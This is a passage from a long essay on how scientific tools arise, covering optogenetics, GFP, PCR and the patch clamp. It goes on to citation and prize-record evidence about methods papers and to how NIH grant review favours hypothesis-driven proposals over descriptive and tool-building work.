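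Boyden, who had trained in physics and electrical engineering, was also looking for a way to control neurons. In *The Birth of Optogenetics*, Boyden (2011) describes late-night brainstorming in 2000 with Karl Deisseroth, then also a student at Stanford. Their first idea was to attach magnetic beads to channels that respond to stretching and pull them open with a magnet. Boyden then thought of using microbial rhodopsins and requested the gene for one from a salt-loving microbe, but he was busy with his thesis and the project stalled. He and Deisseroth had gone back to the beads when he read Nagel's 2003 paper, and they asked Nagel for the gene it described. At about one in the morning on 4 August 2004, Boyden shone blue light on a dish of neurons carrying that gene, and the first cell he tested fired.

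They were lucky that the natural protein worked without modification, and that the mammalian brain already contains the small molecule the protein needs to absorb light. They published in August 2005, and several other groups reported similar results within months. Later improvements were more deliberate. Boyden's laboratory screened microbes for proteins that would silence neurons. Deisseroth (2021), in *From microbial membrane proteins to the mysteries of emotion*, describes altering a channel at a position that biochemists had already studied in another rhodopsin. This change helped researchers target single cells in living brains.

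### Finding the part and building the tool

In three of the four histories, somebody curious about an organism found a part, and somebody with a use in mind later built the tool around it. In the fourth, PCR, the method came first and the part improved it. The delay between finding the part and using it in the tool was 25 years for CRISPR, 32 for GFP, 19 for Brock's bacterium and only three for channelrhodopsin. But Boyden's group later found that the first microbial rhodopsin, which biologists had known since 1971, could silence neurons reasonably well. He suggests that neuroscientists could perhaps have had such a tool decades earlier, which is probably too optimistic because nobody in the 1970s could have put the gene into a living brain. Nagel had that protein working in frog eggs by 1995, though, and after that the main thing missing may have been someone who knew about both rhodopsins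 and neurons.

Knowing what tool was needed wasn't enough either. Crick had asked for control of single cell types 26 years before the first channelrhodopsin paper in neurons, and Boyden's account of the work doesn't mention him. In 2002, Gero Miesenböck made neurons respond to light using three fruit fly genes, but the response was too slow and the system too complicated for most laboratories. Until Hegemann and Nagel published their work on channelrhodopsin, researchers who knew what they wanted had to use less suitable components.

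The second stage is more informative about the choice between tools and questions. Chalfie wanted to see a gene at work in a living worm, and Mullis wanted to read one letter of DNA. Both were doing question-first research that required a new tool, and each tool turned out to have many other uses. Boyden and Deisseroth came closer to tool-first research because they wanted a general way to control neurons, but as neuroscientists they had a good idea of the experiments it would allow. Shimomura, Brock and Hegemann were also answering questions, but nobody would have recognised those questions as leading to a tool.

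### Tools made to order

The patch clamp had no such first stage. By the 1970s physiologists suspected that current enters a cell through individual channels, but they could record only the combined current of many channels, and background noise hid the current through any one. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann wanted to see a single channel open. They pressed the tip of a very fine glass pipette against a muscle fibre to record only from the tiny patch of membrane underneath, and in 1976 they reported small, abrupt steps in the current as channels opened and closed. They later found that gentle suction made a much tighter seal between pipette and membrane. The patch clamp became a standard way of recording from cells of all kinds, and Boyden was using it that night in 2004.

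Other tools came from engineers working to a specification. GCaMP, a common indicator in calcium imaging, joins a form of GFP to a protein that binds calcium. Early versions often missed single impulses. A team at the Janelia Research Campus made hundreds of variants, tested them in neurons, and in 2013 published a set called GCaMP6, the most sensitive of which could detect single impulses in living mice. NHGRI likewise set a target of $1,000 per genome and paid groups to develop cheaper sequencing.

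Both projects started with a working tool and a number to improve. Neher and Sakmann had no such tool, but like Silva before he made his mice, they knew what they wanted to see and why existing methods couldn't show it. Building a tool for a specific purpose seems to go well when someone can say in advance what would count as success. It also depends on what is already available. GCaMP, for example, could not have existed without GFP, which Shimomura found in jellyfish.

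### What optogenetics settled

An electrode stimulates every cell near its tip, and a drug can take minutes to act. Optogenetics let researchers use light to switch on one type of cell for a few milliseconds, which let them answer some old questions.

Since the late 1980s, neuroscientists had thought that one kind of cell in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, promotes movement and another suppresses it. The two kinds are mixed together, so an electrode can't stimulate one alone. In 2010, Alexxai Kravitz and his colleagues used optogenetics to activate each kind separately with light. Activating the first kind made mice move more, and activating the second made them freeze or slow down.

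Down To Earth's *How pond algae led to a Nobel prize* describes an optogenetics experiment on memory that Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT published in 2012. The researchers gave mice a mild shock in one cage and tagged the hippocampal cells that were active at the time. Days later, in a different cage, they switched those cells on with light, and the mice froze as if they remembered the shock. Mice that had never been shocked did not freeze. Earlier researchers had shown that damaging the hippocampus could impair memories of this kind, but not that activating particular cells was enough to bring one back.

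The Nobel press release, quoted in The Indian Express' *Medicine Nobel goes to scientists who can ‘control brain using light’* (2026), credits optogenetics with "establishing a causal link" between circuits and behaviour. That is fair, but the technique links behaviour to what the researcher did to the cells, which may be unlike anything the brain does on its own. Three years after the striatum experiment, another group recorded from both kinds of cell in freely moving mice and found that both became active when a mouse started to move. The earlier experiment had shown what each kind can do alone, but how they normally work together remained an open question.

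### Silencing an area and removing it

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found a more serious problem. When silencing a brain area disrupts a behaviour, researchers usually conclude that the area helps to produce it. Otchy's group compared brief silencing with permanent removal of the same area in two species.

Researchers trained rats to press a lever twice with a set interval between presses, until each rat had its own precise routine. When they briefly silenced the motor cortex, the routine broke down. But rats whose motor cortex they had destroyed could still perform the routine after recovering from surgery. Similarly, silencing an area called Nif in zebra finches badly disrupted their learned songs, yet finches without Nif were singing normally again within days.

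In the birds, the group traced the reason to HVC, an area that controls song and receives signals from Nif. HVC can produce the song without those signals, but it stopped working properly when they were cut off suddenly. After Nif was permanently removed, HVC activity and the song returned to normal over the same few days. So the silencing experiment had measured HVC's reaction to a sudden loss of input, and a researcher who had done only that experiment would have wrongly concluded that the birds need Nif to produce the song.

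Otchy's group mainly used a drug to silence the areas, but the same thing can happen with light, which acts faster and gives the rest of the brain even less time to adjust. Targeting cells more precisely doesn't help, because the misleading effect occurs in cells the tool doesn't directly affect.

Removing or silencing part of the brain can also make it look less important than it is. *Methods matter* gives the example of two brain areas in monkeys that can each trigger eye movements. A monkey soon recovers if researchers destroy one of them, and only the loss of both causes lasting harm. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that zebra finches need for singing. The song was badly disrupted for about two months and then recovered, although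 activity in the circuit had only partly returned to normal. A researcher who tested the birds only at the end would have missed the neurons' role.

Ablating a component of an artificial network resembles briefly silencing neurons. The weights stay fixed, so later layers don't adapt to the missing input as a brain might over days, and a behaviour may fail because those layers receive values that never occurred in training. This is one reason researchers often replace a component's activation with its average value instead of zero.

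### The research that led to no tool

People usually tell histories like these to argue for funding curiosity-driven research. Torres-Fernández (2026), in *Premio Nobel de Fisiología o Medicina 2026*, presents this year's prize to Deisseroth, Hegemann and Nagel as an example of how basic research ends up helping humanity, and Hindustan Times draws a similar lesson. The histories show that curiosity-driven research can lead to important tools that nobody could have predicted. But like Dyson's count of revolutions, they start from successes, so they can't show how often this happens. Even if tool-building projects succeeded more often, a funder couldn't safely drop curiosity-driven research, because those projects might rely on parts discovered through it.

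How much credit curiosity-driven research gets also depends on how far back the historian looks. A history of CRISPR that started in 2007, for example, would begin with a yoghurt company solving a commercial problem. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense traced about 20 weapons systems back about 20 years and found that undirected basic science had contributed less than 1% of the key steps. The National Science Foundation soon sponsored a similar study, which traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, back about 50 years and found that about 70% of the key steps came from research with no application in view.

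Accounts of who did what also differ. Hindustan Times credits Deisseroth with the idea of putting channelrhodopsin into neurons. Boyden remembers suggesting that they contact Nagel, and Hegemann and Nagel say that the neuroscientists were "taking our suggestion into account". These accounts could all be partly true, but their differences make it harder to say whether the decisive idea came from the curiosity-driven biologists or the engineers.

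Failed attempts to build a tool leave some record. Boyden mentions the magnetic beads, and Miesenböck's system is in the literature. Curiosity-driven research leaves no similar record of the studies that never led to a tool, because a biologist who finds out how an alga swims has succeeded whether or not anyone makes a tool from it. To count those studies, someone would have to find out what became of every microbiology grant from a year such as 1966.

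In *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) followed more than 360,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 30% led to a paper that a patent later cited, and basic research did about as well as applied research. Because the sample includes grants that produced nothing useful, it is better evidence for funding curiosity-driven research than stories of successes such as GFP. But a patent citation is a far weaker sign of success than a tool that thousands of laboratories use, and such tools are so rare that even a sample this large might contain only a few.

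## Citation counts and prize records as evidence about tools

The easiest way to find the tools that thousands of laboratories use is to look at the most-cited papers. In 2014 *Nature* listed the 100 most-cited papers in the Web of Science, a database of journal articles. A 1951 paper by the biochemist Oliver Lowry and his colleagues on measuring how much protein a solution contains came first, with more than 305,000 citations. Gizmodo's *What are the most cited research papers of all time* reported that papers on methods and software dominated the list. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA, with 5,207 citations, was not on it.

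Methods papers, which present a tool, have led lists of the most-cited papers for decades. Pendlebury's *The 4 Most Cited Papers* put them first among papers cited between 1955 and 1987. Grimwade's *Methods Rule* later found that they still led in the life sciences, but the tools had changed from chemical tests of what cells contain to computer analysis of DNA and protein sequences.

In 2025 *Nature* used five databases to list the 25 most-cited papers of the twenty-first century. The top paper describes a way of building very deep neural networks, and Victoria Bela reported in the South China Morning Post that it may become the most-cited paper of all time within five years. Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century* says the list "overwhelmingly features" methods papers and software. A blog post, *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (2025), classifies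 nine of the 25 as AI, though the label is loose, since one of them presents a general statistics program. Eight of the nine present a tool or a dataset, and the other is a review article.

Most-cited lists for a single field can look more balanced between tools and findings. The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025) found that AI and technical advances such as Neuropixels were prominent, but so were prizewinning findings about ion channels and about a brain area that responds to faces.

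### What a citation to a tool records

*Characterizing highly cited method and non-method papers using citation contexts* (Small, 2018) examined the sentences in which later papers cited the 1,000 most-cited biomedical papers. Small used these sentences to classify a sample of the papers, then trained a program on that sample to classify the rest. Words about usefulness were the best indicators of methods papers, while hedging words, which signal doubt, were important for identifying the others. So biologists seem to cite tools to say that they used them, and findings when discussing how far to believe them. The result is partly circular, because Small classified the papers using the same sentences, but it fits how scientists ordinarily write.

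Citations are an incomplete count even of a tool's users. The second paper on the 2025 list is a 2001 guide to analysing data on gene activity. According to Slashdot, the guide was written specifically so that people could cite it, after journal reviewers had rejected references to a technical manual. The technique was presumably just as useful when its users could only cite the manual. The sociologist Misha Teplitskiy commented that scientists say they value methods, theory and discoveries, but "in practice the methods get cited more".

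Citation counts also depend on the period they cover. *Essential Science Indicators*, a guide from Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science, says that papers reporting discoveries can gain citations quickly and then be cited less often, whereas methods papers can gain them gradually over several years as the method spreads. Counts over fifty years will therefore tend to favour tools, and counts over a few years will tend to undervalue them, which is another reason for caution about the NIH staff's figures for recent BRAIN awards.

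Popular tools aren't necessarily accurate. Gardner, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice*, collected independent tests that ranked biological software by accuracy. They found that citation counts were a poor guide to accuracy, and that sustained improvement by a program's developers was a better one. A laboratory that chooses software because it is widely cited may therefore repeat other laboratories' mistakes.

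### The typical tool

*Bioinformatics programs are 31-fold over-represented among the highest impact scientific papers* (2016) looked at the 20 most-cited papers of each year over two decades. Papers on bioinformatics, the use of software to analyse biological data, made up 34% of them but only about 1% of all papers.

In contrast, *A large-scale analysis of bioinformatics code on GitHub* started from papers that present software, whether or not anyone had adopted it. Of these papers, 28% had no citations from articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and 68% had fewer than five. These counts are somewhat low because the archive doesn't hold every paper and some of the software was new. Most papers also have few citations. In the Web of Science in 2014, only about one paper in 4,000 had more than 1,000 citations.

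Use may be low partly because bioinformaticians have an incentive to build something new. In *A Survey of Bioinformatics Database and Software Usage through Mining the Literature*, Duck, Nenadic and colleagues (2016) searched PubMed Central for mentions of databases and software and found that the bioinformatics literature emphasises developing new ones.

To find out whether methods papers are cited more than others, researchers need to compare papers at every citation level. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) made this comparison for 3.1 million papers from 1980 to 2019 in the natural sciences, medicine, engineering and agriculture. They sampled the top 1% of papers by citations, the bottom 1%, and three narrow bands in between. Methods papers made up 30% to 50% of each group.

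The paper presents this as evidence that methods are important throughout science. But it also means a methods paper is not much more likely than any other to do well. Suppose 40% of all papers are methods papers. If they also make up 40% of the top 1%, a methods paper has the same 1% chance as any other of getting there. Even if they make up 50% of the top 1%, the highest share in the reported range, the chance is 1.25% for a methods paper and about 0.8% for any other. That advantage is much smaller than their advantage in the top 100. Most of the advantage seems to lie at the extreme top, among a handful of tools that nearly everyone in a field uses.

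The estimate depends on how Krauss and colleagues identified methods papers. They chose ten pairs of journals, such as the *Journal of Neuroscience* and the *Journal of Neuroscience Methods*, and trained a program to tell which kind of journal a paper came from, using the words in its title and abstract. It was right 94% of the time. They then applied it to all 3.1 million papers, although none of the 20 journals covers clinical medicine or agriculture. A GPT model was right only 58% of the time on the same task, or 64% after seeing examples. Krauss and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the model, but it could also mean that a paper's journal is a poor guide to whether a reader would say it presents a method.

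Krauss and colleagues also report that the share of methods papers rose from about 20% to 40% over the period, with the sharpest rise between 1988 and 1991. They attribute the rise to cheap computers and larger datasets. That is plausible, but the Web of Science has few abstracts from before 1991, and a program that reads abstracts might give different results once they start to appear. They say that they excluded papers without abstracts and that fewer than 3% had missing information, so this may not be the explanation, but it would be worth checking.

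### Disruption

Some researchers have tried to measure how a paper changes its field, not just how often people cite it. A common measure, which the sociologist Russell Funk helped to devise, looks at whether later scientists still cite the work that a paper built on. Let *F* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only the references. The score is

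*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*).

The disruption index runs from −1, for a paper that consolidates earlier work, to 1, for a paper that displaces it. Leahey, Lee and Funk (2023), in *What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?*, distinguished new methods, new theories and new results. They identified which kind each paper offered by using "Citation Classics", essays in which researchers explained how their highly cited work came about. New methods tended to be more disruptive and new theories less so, while new results made no consistent difference.

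Some of this may again come from how people cite tools. Suppose 900 biology papers cite a protein test alone, 100 cite it together with the chemistry behind it, and 500 other papers cite only the chemistry. The test scores (900 − 100) / 1,500, or about 0.53. The 900 papers might leave out the chemistry because the test made it obsolete, or because biologists can run the test without knowing how it works. By contrast, people who propose a new theory, or later argue about it, usually have to discuss the old one. Every paper in the sample was already a classic, so the result can't show what a typical new method does.

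### Krauss's histories of discoveries

Prize records also cover discoveries that scientists no longer cite much. Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has used them to argue for the importance of tools.

Krauss's data cover more than 750 major discoveries, including every one that won a Nobel Prize. An early analysis, *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024), found that 25% of the discoveries since 1900 did not combine observation, experiment and hypothesis testing, as textbooks say science should. The only thing all the discoveries had in common was that they required sophisticated methods or instruments. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traced more than 350 fields to their origins and concluded that each had depended on a new method or tool. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026),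 scientists reported a lucky moment in about one in six of the discoveries. Krauss argues that these discoveries typically came from using a powerful new tool for the first time, so other people with the same tool could have made them too.

Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, classifies a Nobel discovery as relying on a new tool if the tool was recently developed and the scientist was the first to apply it to that problem. The tool can be an invention, an extension or combination of older tools, or something borrowed from another field. Tools include microscopes and particle accelerators, but also calculus, statistics and randomised trials. He classifies a discovery as testing a hypothesis if the published study proposed an explanation and examined it.

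With a definition this broad, it would be hard to find a discovery that didn't need a tool, since even a theorist uses mathematics. In an earlier paper, *Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation*, Krauss also counted abilities of the mind as methods, although *Discovery tools* leaves them out. If every discovery used a sophisticated method, nearly every study that discovered nothing did too, so the use of a method can't explain why some studies made discoveries and others didn't. Requiring the tool to be new to the problem is stricter, but a major discovery is by definition new, so it will often have involved using some technique in a way nobody had before.

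The same difficulty affects evidence from the history of fields. About a quarter of Krauss's fields are themselves methods or tools, such as X-ray crystallography and econometrics. These fields began with their tools by definition, so they don't show that new tools cause new fields. The other three quarters are more informative, though a tool can be necessary for a field without explaining when the field began.

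Krauss gives X-rays as an example of apparent luck. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895 with a discharge tube, a glass tube that passes electricity through thin gas. Physicists had been using such tubes for about twenty years, and some had probably produced X-rays without realising it. An improved tube had appeared shortly before, which fits Krauss's account. But many people had a tube that could have revealed X-rays, and Röntgen was the one who investigated the unexpected glow.

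Krauss's comparison also has the same weakness as Dyson's count. He compares prizewinning tools with other prizewinning discoveries, so every case is a success.

By his figures, 17% of the discoveries since 1900 did not test a hypothesis, so 83% did, though he doesn't emphasise this. But Fazio's interviews suggest that authors have an incentive to present a finding as if the hypothesis had come first. If they often do so, some of the 83% were really exploratory.

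### Whether the tool or the question came first

Even where a tool clearly made a discovery possible, the question may have come first. In *Discovery tools*, Krauss uses LIGO, the detector that found gravitational waves in 2015, to illustrate how new methods lead to discoveries. But LIGO is also a clear example of a tool built to answer a question. Physicists designed it to measure a change in distance of about one ten-thousandth of the width of a proton because Einstein's theory predicted the waves and no existing instrument could detect them.

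Krauss's own account of the ten tools behind the most Nobel discoveries, including the electron microscope, PCR and modern statistics, supports the same conclusion. He finds that their inventors had generally run into the limits of an existing tool during their own research. Theodor Svedberg, for instance, was already studying tiny particles when he built the ultracentrifuge, because the available microscope didn't reveal enough about them. Charles Townes, who built the maser, the forerunner of the laser, is the closest to an exception, because he had no specific application in mind.

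Many of these inventors were young and spent very little. Three of the ten published the tool as part of their doctoral research. Marion Bradford's 1976 protein test also came out of a PhD, and its paper was one of only three with more than 100,000 citations when Times Higher Education reported on it in *One of most cited papers ever 'was just my grad school work'*. Krauss estimates that six of the ten tools cost less than $1,000 in today's money to develop and the other four less than $10,000. Those estimates mostly cover equipment and materials for a first version, not wages or the work of Mullis's colleagues at Cetus, who made PCR reliable. Krauss also doesn't count the cheap prototypes that never worked.

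He concludes that funders should set up "methods labs" dedicated to inventing tools. His best precedents are Cambridge's Cavendish Laboratory and Bell Labs in the United States, but he acknowledges that neither was founded to advance scientific methods. He also credits Bell Labs with Jack Kilby's microchip, but Kilby built it at Texas Instruments. The two laboratories are good evidence that able people working on hard problems near other toolmakers will produce tools, but weaker evidence for laboratories that start with the tools.

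Krauss's data support the claim that a few tools have very large effects across many fields. Each of his top ten tools contributed to at least four later Nobel discoveries, and X-ray devices, microscopes, spectrometers and statistical techniques each made more than ten fields possible. A funder deciding whether to build tools should therefore not base the decision on the effects of a typical tool.

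Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tool takes 100 weeks to build, that one in 100 saves other researchers 10,000 weeks, and that each of the rest saves 20. The average saving is about 120 weeks, so building tools saves time overall, although 99 out of 100 tools take longer to build than the time they save. A funder who pays for 100 tools has a 63% chance of getting at least one of the valuable ones. A team that can build only three has a 3% chance, and will most likely spend 300 weeks to save 60. The team can improve its odds only if it has some way to predict which tools other people will need.

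## Grant review and the low standing of descriptive research

Most American biologists depend on grant reviewers to predict which tools will be useful. Those reviewers have a reputation for preferring proposals that test hypotheses. If they deserve it, the histories of tools and programmes partly reflect what reviewers would fund, as well as what worked.

### Writing and scoring an NIH grant

The standard NIH grant, the R01, usually supports one laboratory's project for up to five years. The applicant writes one page of "specific aims", then up to 12 pages explaining why the work matters, what is new about it and how the laboratory will do it. The application goes to a panel of scientists called a study section. Usually three members read it closely and score it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel normally discusses only the better-scoring half of its applications, and then every member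 scores those. NIH averages the scores and ranks each application against others the panel has seen recently. Most members score many applications they haven't studied in detail, so the aims page has a lot of influence.

*Descriptive Science* (Casadevall and Fang, 2008) gives an example that shows what suits the aims page of a grant application. A laboratory measures many of the signalling proteins that cells release during an infection and finds that one of them increases. A proposal to measure all the proteins is clear enough, but the applicant can't say what the measurements will show or what they would mean. The hypothesis that the protein that increased slows the infection divides easily into two aims, blocking the protein to see if the infection gets worse and adding more to see if it gets better. Reviewers can tell what each result would mean and whether the laboratory has the skills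 to get it.

NIH's application instructions call for goals and expected outcomes but don't require a hypothesis. Their examples of suitable objectives include solving a specific problem and developing new technology, as well as testing a hypothesis. NIH's advice to applicants, however, has leaned towards hypothesis-driven research. Case Western Reserve University's *Philosophy faculty member examines hypothesis vs exploratory funding divide* quotes NIH guidance that a strong application is "driven by a strong, solid hypothesis", with the aims as milestones towards testing it.

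### What the funders' documents show

In a 2009 article in *Cell*, the philosopher Maureen O'Malley and three colleagues examined the guidelines of NIH, the US National Science Foundation and the BBSRC, Britain's main public funder of non-medical biology. They concluded that all three treated experiments mainly as a way to test existing hypotheses. The agencies offered grants for exploratory research, which starts without a hypothesis, but described it as an early stage that leads up to the real work. O'Malley's group thought this could discourage researchers from moving back and forth between exploring and testing later in a project.

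One of those colleagues, Chris Haufe, then examined the reasons for this preference in *Why do funding agencies favor hypothesis testing?* (2013). Haufe analysed NIH's review process and found a practical reason alongside the philosophical one. When a project tests a hypothesis, reviewers can use the theory behind it to judge what would count as a test and why the answer would matter. They have much less to guide them when a project is exploratory, and Haufe thinks agencies "have little sense of how to detect good science" of that kind. This explanation is persuasive because it doesn't require anyone to be prejudiced. A panel could value both kinds of research equally and still score the hypothesis-testing project higher, because it knows more about what it would be funding.

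Both studies examined documents, so they can show what agencies tell applicants but not how panels scored proposals. They also aren't independent, since Haufe worked on both.

Garrido Wainer, Hirmas-Montecinos and Trujillo Osorio (2022), in *The policy of testing hypotheses in Chilean science*, doubt that official guidelines matter as much as O'Malley and Haufe assume. They examine a grant from FONDECYT, a Chilean programme whose guidelines explicitly promote hypothesis-driven research. The grant funded the neuroscientist Pedro Maldonado from 1998 to 2001 to test a theory about how groups of neurons encode what an animal sees. It paid for a laboratory setup for studying vision while animals look around freely, and the setup would have worked about as well if the theory had been wrong. So an officially hypothesis-driven grant can also fund a tool. This is one case, and the account relies partly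 on Maldonado's recollections.

### How "descriptive" became a criticism

Fischman, in *The 'Descriptive' Curse* (2003), wrote that anyone who had served on a grant panel had heard sound work called "too descriptive" and knew that this usually meant rejection. Arturo Casadevall saw the same criticism in journal reviews after he became an editor of *Infection and Immunity* in 2005. In *Arturo Casadevall Speaks on Curiosity, Resilience, and Scientific Integrity*, he recalls getting upset with reviewers who dismissed papers as descriptive, and complaining to Ferric Fang, another editor. They wrote two essays that draw on their experience but don't count how often reviewers use the word.

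The first essay points out that astronomy and palaeontology are almost entirely descriptive, and that the theory of evolution depends on centuries of description. The second, *Mechanistic Science* (Casadevall and Fang, 2009), notes that reviewers use "mechanistic" and "descriptive" as if they meant "good" and "bad", and argues that there is no clear line between mechanistic and descriptive research. Casadevall and Fang imagine a scientist in a dark room who wants to explain the light that appears when someone lights a candle. The candle explains the light, the flame explains the candle's light, combustion explains the flame, and so on down to quantum mechanics. Each mechanism becomes a description that needs a deeper mechanism. A molecule's structure is little more than a list of where its atoms are, yet the structure of DNA suggested how cells copy their genes.

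They don't reject the preference, though. Their journal's instructions ruled out "purely descriptive" papers, and the first essay mostly explains that rule. They think that because microbiologists can do experiments, someone who finds that a protein increases during infection should go on to block it and see what happens. They advise reviewers to call a paper descriptive only if they also name the missing experiment.

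That is a fair standard for a survey of a few dozen proteins, where the same laboratory could do the next experiment. It is much less fair for a genome or a connectome, because the description is the difficult part and other people will use it in thousands of different experiments.

### The case for asking for a hypothesis

Reviewers have good reasons besides convenience to ask for a hypothesis. A hypothesis helps them judge whether a project is feasible. It also limits aimless data collection, because an applicant who knows which effect to look for can work out how many animals or samples are enough. Wiley, who models signalling in cells, says in *Hypothesis-Free?* that even "discovery-driven research" makes no sense without some hypothesis. Felin and colleagues make a similar argument.

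The third reason is that failure is easier to see when a study tests a hypothesis. If blocking the protein changes nothing, the hypothesis was probably wrong. A survey will almost always produce data, so it is hard to tell when one has failed. The Human Brain Project had this problem on a very large scale.

However, a project can have a clear test of success without a hypothesis, as the Human Genome Project and GCaMP did. When an applicant wants to build a tool, reviewers could therefore ask for a specification instead, and keep most of the benefits of requiring a hypothesis.

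Requiring a hypothesis can also lead researchers to add one for show. Physics Today's *Pretending to hypothesize* recounts how the biologist McNeill Alexander heard from a colleague who did hypothesis-driven research because a British funder wanted it. Alexander and the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom then examined 100 recent papers from two journals that publish work on biomechanics. Of these, 58 gave testing a hypothesis as an aim and none gave exploration. In 31% of the 58, or about 18 papers, they strongly suspected that the hypothesis had played no part in the study. Judging this from finished papers involves some guesswork, and papers aren't grant applications. But applicants have at least as much reason to add a hypothesis as authors do, and one added for show gives a review panel little information.

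### Whether the panels choose well

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) tested whether panels can predict results, using more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better scores led to more papers and citations, even after adjusting for the applicants' past record. A score one standard deviation worse went with about 15% fewer citations. This supports the panels, but the sample contains only funded applications. Fang, Casadevall and Anthony Bowen reanalysed the data in 2016 and found that scores predicted productivity poorly among grants in the top fifth of the rankings. Panels therefore seem able to spot weak proposals but not to rank the good ones, and NIH has been able to fund only about a fifth of applications in recent years.

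Neither analysis separated exploratory proposals from the rest. The closest experiment to such a comparison was at a medical school, where Kevin Boudreau and his colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers each score 15 short proposals on one area of disease without knowing who had written them. They measured novelty by how many of a proposal's pairs of keywords had never appeared together in earlier papers. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. This is evidence that reviewers avoid unfamiliar combinations of ideas, but a hypothesis can be highly novel and a survey can be routine, so the result shows little about how they treat descriptive research.

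The best evidence on outcomes comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), a study of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). HHMI is a private funder that funds people instead of projects. Its investigators get renewable five-year appointments, can change direction freely, and face a fairly lenient first review. NIH grants have shorter cycles and aims that the applicant sets in advance, and a project that fails is unlikely to win renewal.

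The researchers compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards. They gave more weight to comparison scientists whose earlier careers looked most like those of the HHMI scientists, then measured how each group's output changed. By their preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number that were among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also moved into new topics more often.

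HHMI investigators also failed more often. After adjusting for the papers' ages, they published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that they were taking bigger risks. HHMI tries to pick future stars, and no comparison can fully rule out that it simply picked well, but good selection alone should have led to fewer failures.

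Still, the study measured the combined effect of the freedom, generous budgets and prestige that come with an HHMI appointment, and many HHMI investigators do ordinary hypothesis-driven research. The results support giving proven scientists more time and tolerating failure, but they don't show that descriptive research or tool-building in particular deserves more money. They are indirectly relevant to tools, because a few tools account for most of the benefit, and a funder that punishes failure will discourage the attempts that might produce one.

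### Changing the rules

One remedy is to set money aside for tools, as the BRAIN Initiative has done, so that tool proposals don't compete with hypothesis-driven ones. On a smaller scale, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, NIH's institute for basic biology, has offered technology grants whose applicants must leave out experiments on specific biological questions. Requiring tool-first research in this way protects tool-builders from criticism for having no hypothesis, but it also prevents them from using the grant to try the tool on a real question, which is often how people find its flaws.

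NIH's main exploratory grant, the R21, offers up to $275,000 over two years and doesn't require preliminary data. Yarkoni, in *To increase sustainability, NIH should yoke success rates to budgets*, found that R21s had lower success rates than R01s at nearly all NIH institutes. The institutes received fewer applications for R21s than for R01s, so a large number of weak applications wasn't an obvious explanation. His figures are from around 2013, and they can't show whether reviewers disliked the proposals or the institutes had set aside less money for them. Either way, a scientist with an exploratory idea would have had a reason to present it as something else. Kern (2013) wanted to move money from heavily pre-planned studies to quick exploratory ones. He argued from the history of discoveries, which leaves out most failed explorations.

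In January 2025 NIH simplified its review criteria for most research grants. Panels used to score significance, innovation, investigators, approach and environment separately. According to NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, they now give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. They judge whether the applicant's expertise and resources are sufficient for the project, but no longer score them. NIH hopes this will reduce the influence of reputation.

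The new criteria don't mention hypotheses. A project can be important because it would create "a valuable conceptual or technical advance", which leaves room for tools. But reviewers must still estimate how likely it is that "compelling, reproducible findings will result", and a survey's findings are hard to predict. The criteria allow uncertain feasibility if the potential advance is large enough, so a sympathetic reviewer can defend an exploratory project. The same criteria apply to R21s and R01s. NIH designed the change to reduce reputational bias and simplify review, and it hasn't published evidence that descriptive proposals now do better. A funder could test this by giving the same proposals to two groups of panels and telling one group to accept a specification in place of a hypothesis.

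### How large programmes avoided the panels

The Human Genome Project, ENCODE and the BRAIN Initiative all relied on special calls for proposals. Scientists reviewed the applications, but they judged them against the programme's existing goals and compared tool proposals only with each other, so a proposal to sequence a million letters of DNA didn't have to compete with a proposal to find out what one protein does.

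These programmes are therefore poor evidence that biologists valued tools more than questions, and the letters against the genome project show that many didn't. Supporters had to persuade Congress and the heads of agencies, and could succeed even if most study sections would have turned them down. Ordinary review may have undervalued tools, in which case the programmes corrected a mistake, or enthusiasts may have got money that their colleagues would have been right to refuse. Only the later use of the results can help show which happened, because the funding decision would look the same either way.

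Counting ordinary grants would mislead in the other direction, because scientists also build tools with money they won to answer questions. Azoulay and colleagues begin their paper with Mario Capecchi, whose method for disabling chosen genes Silva later used to make his mice. In 1980 Capecchi applied to NIH with three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, but thought the third, gene targeting in mammalian cells, was so unlikely to work that it was "not worthy of pursuit". They did not object to its lack of a hypothesis. NIH awarded the grant and advised him to drop the third project, but he spent most of the money on it anyway. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice.

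## Testing analysis methods on systems whose workings are known

NIH's reviewers had to guess in 1980 whether Capecchi's gene targeting would work, but researchers can sometimes check a method of analysis by trying it on a system they already understand. If the system contains a known mechanism, they can see how often the method misses it. They can also see how often the method finds something that isn't there by using a system that contains nothing of interest, like the random DNA that Eddy wanted to use with ENCODE's assays. In 2009, for example, Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their analysis found activity in its brain until they corrected for having tested thousands of places.

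### A broken radio

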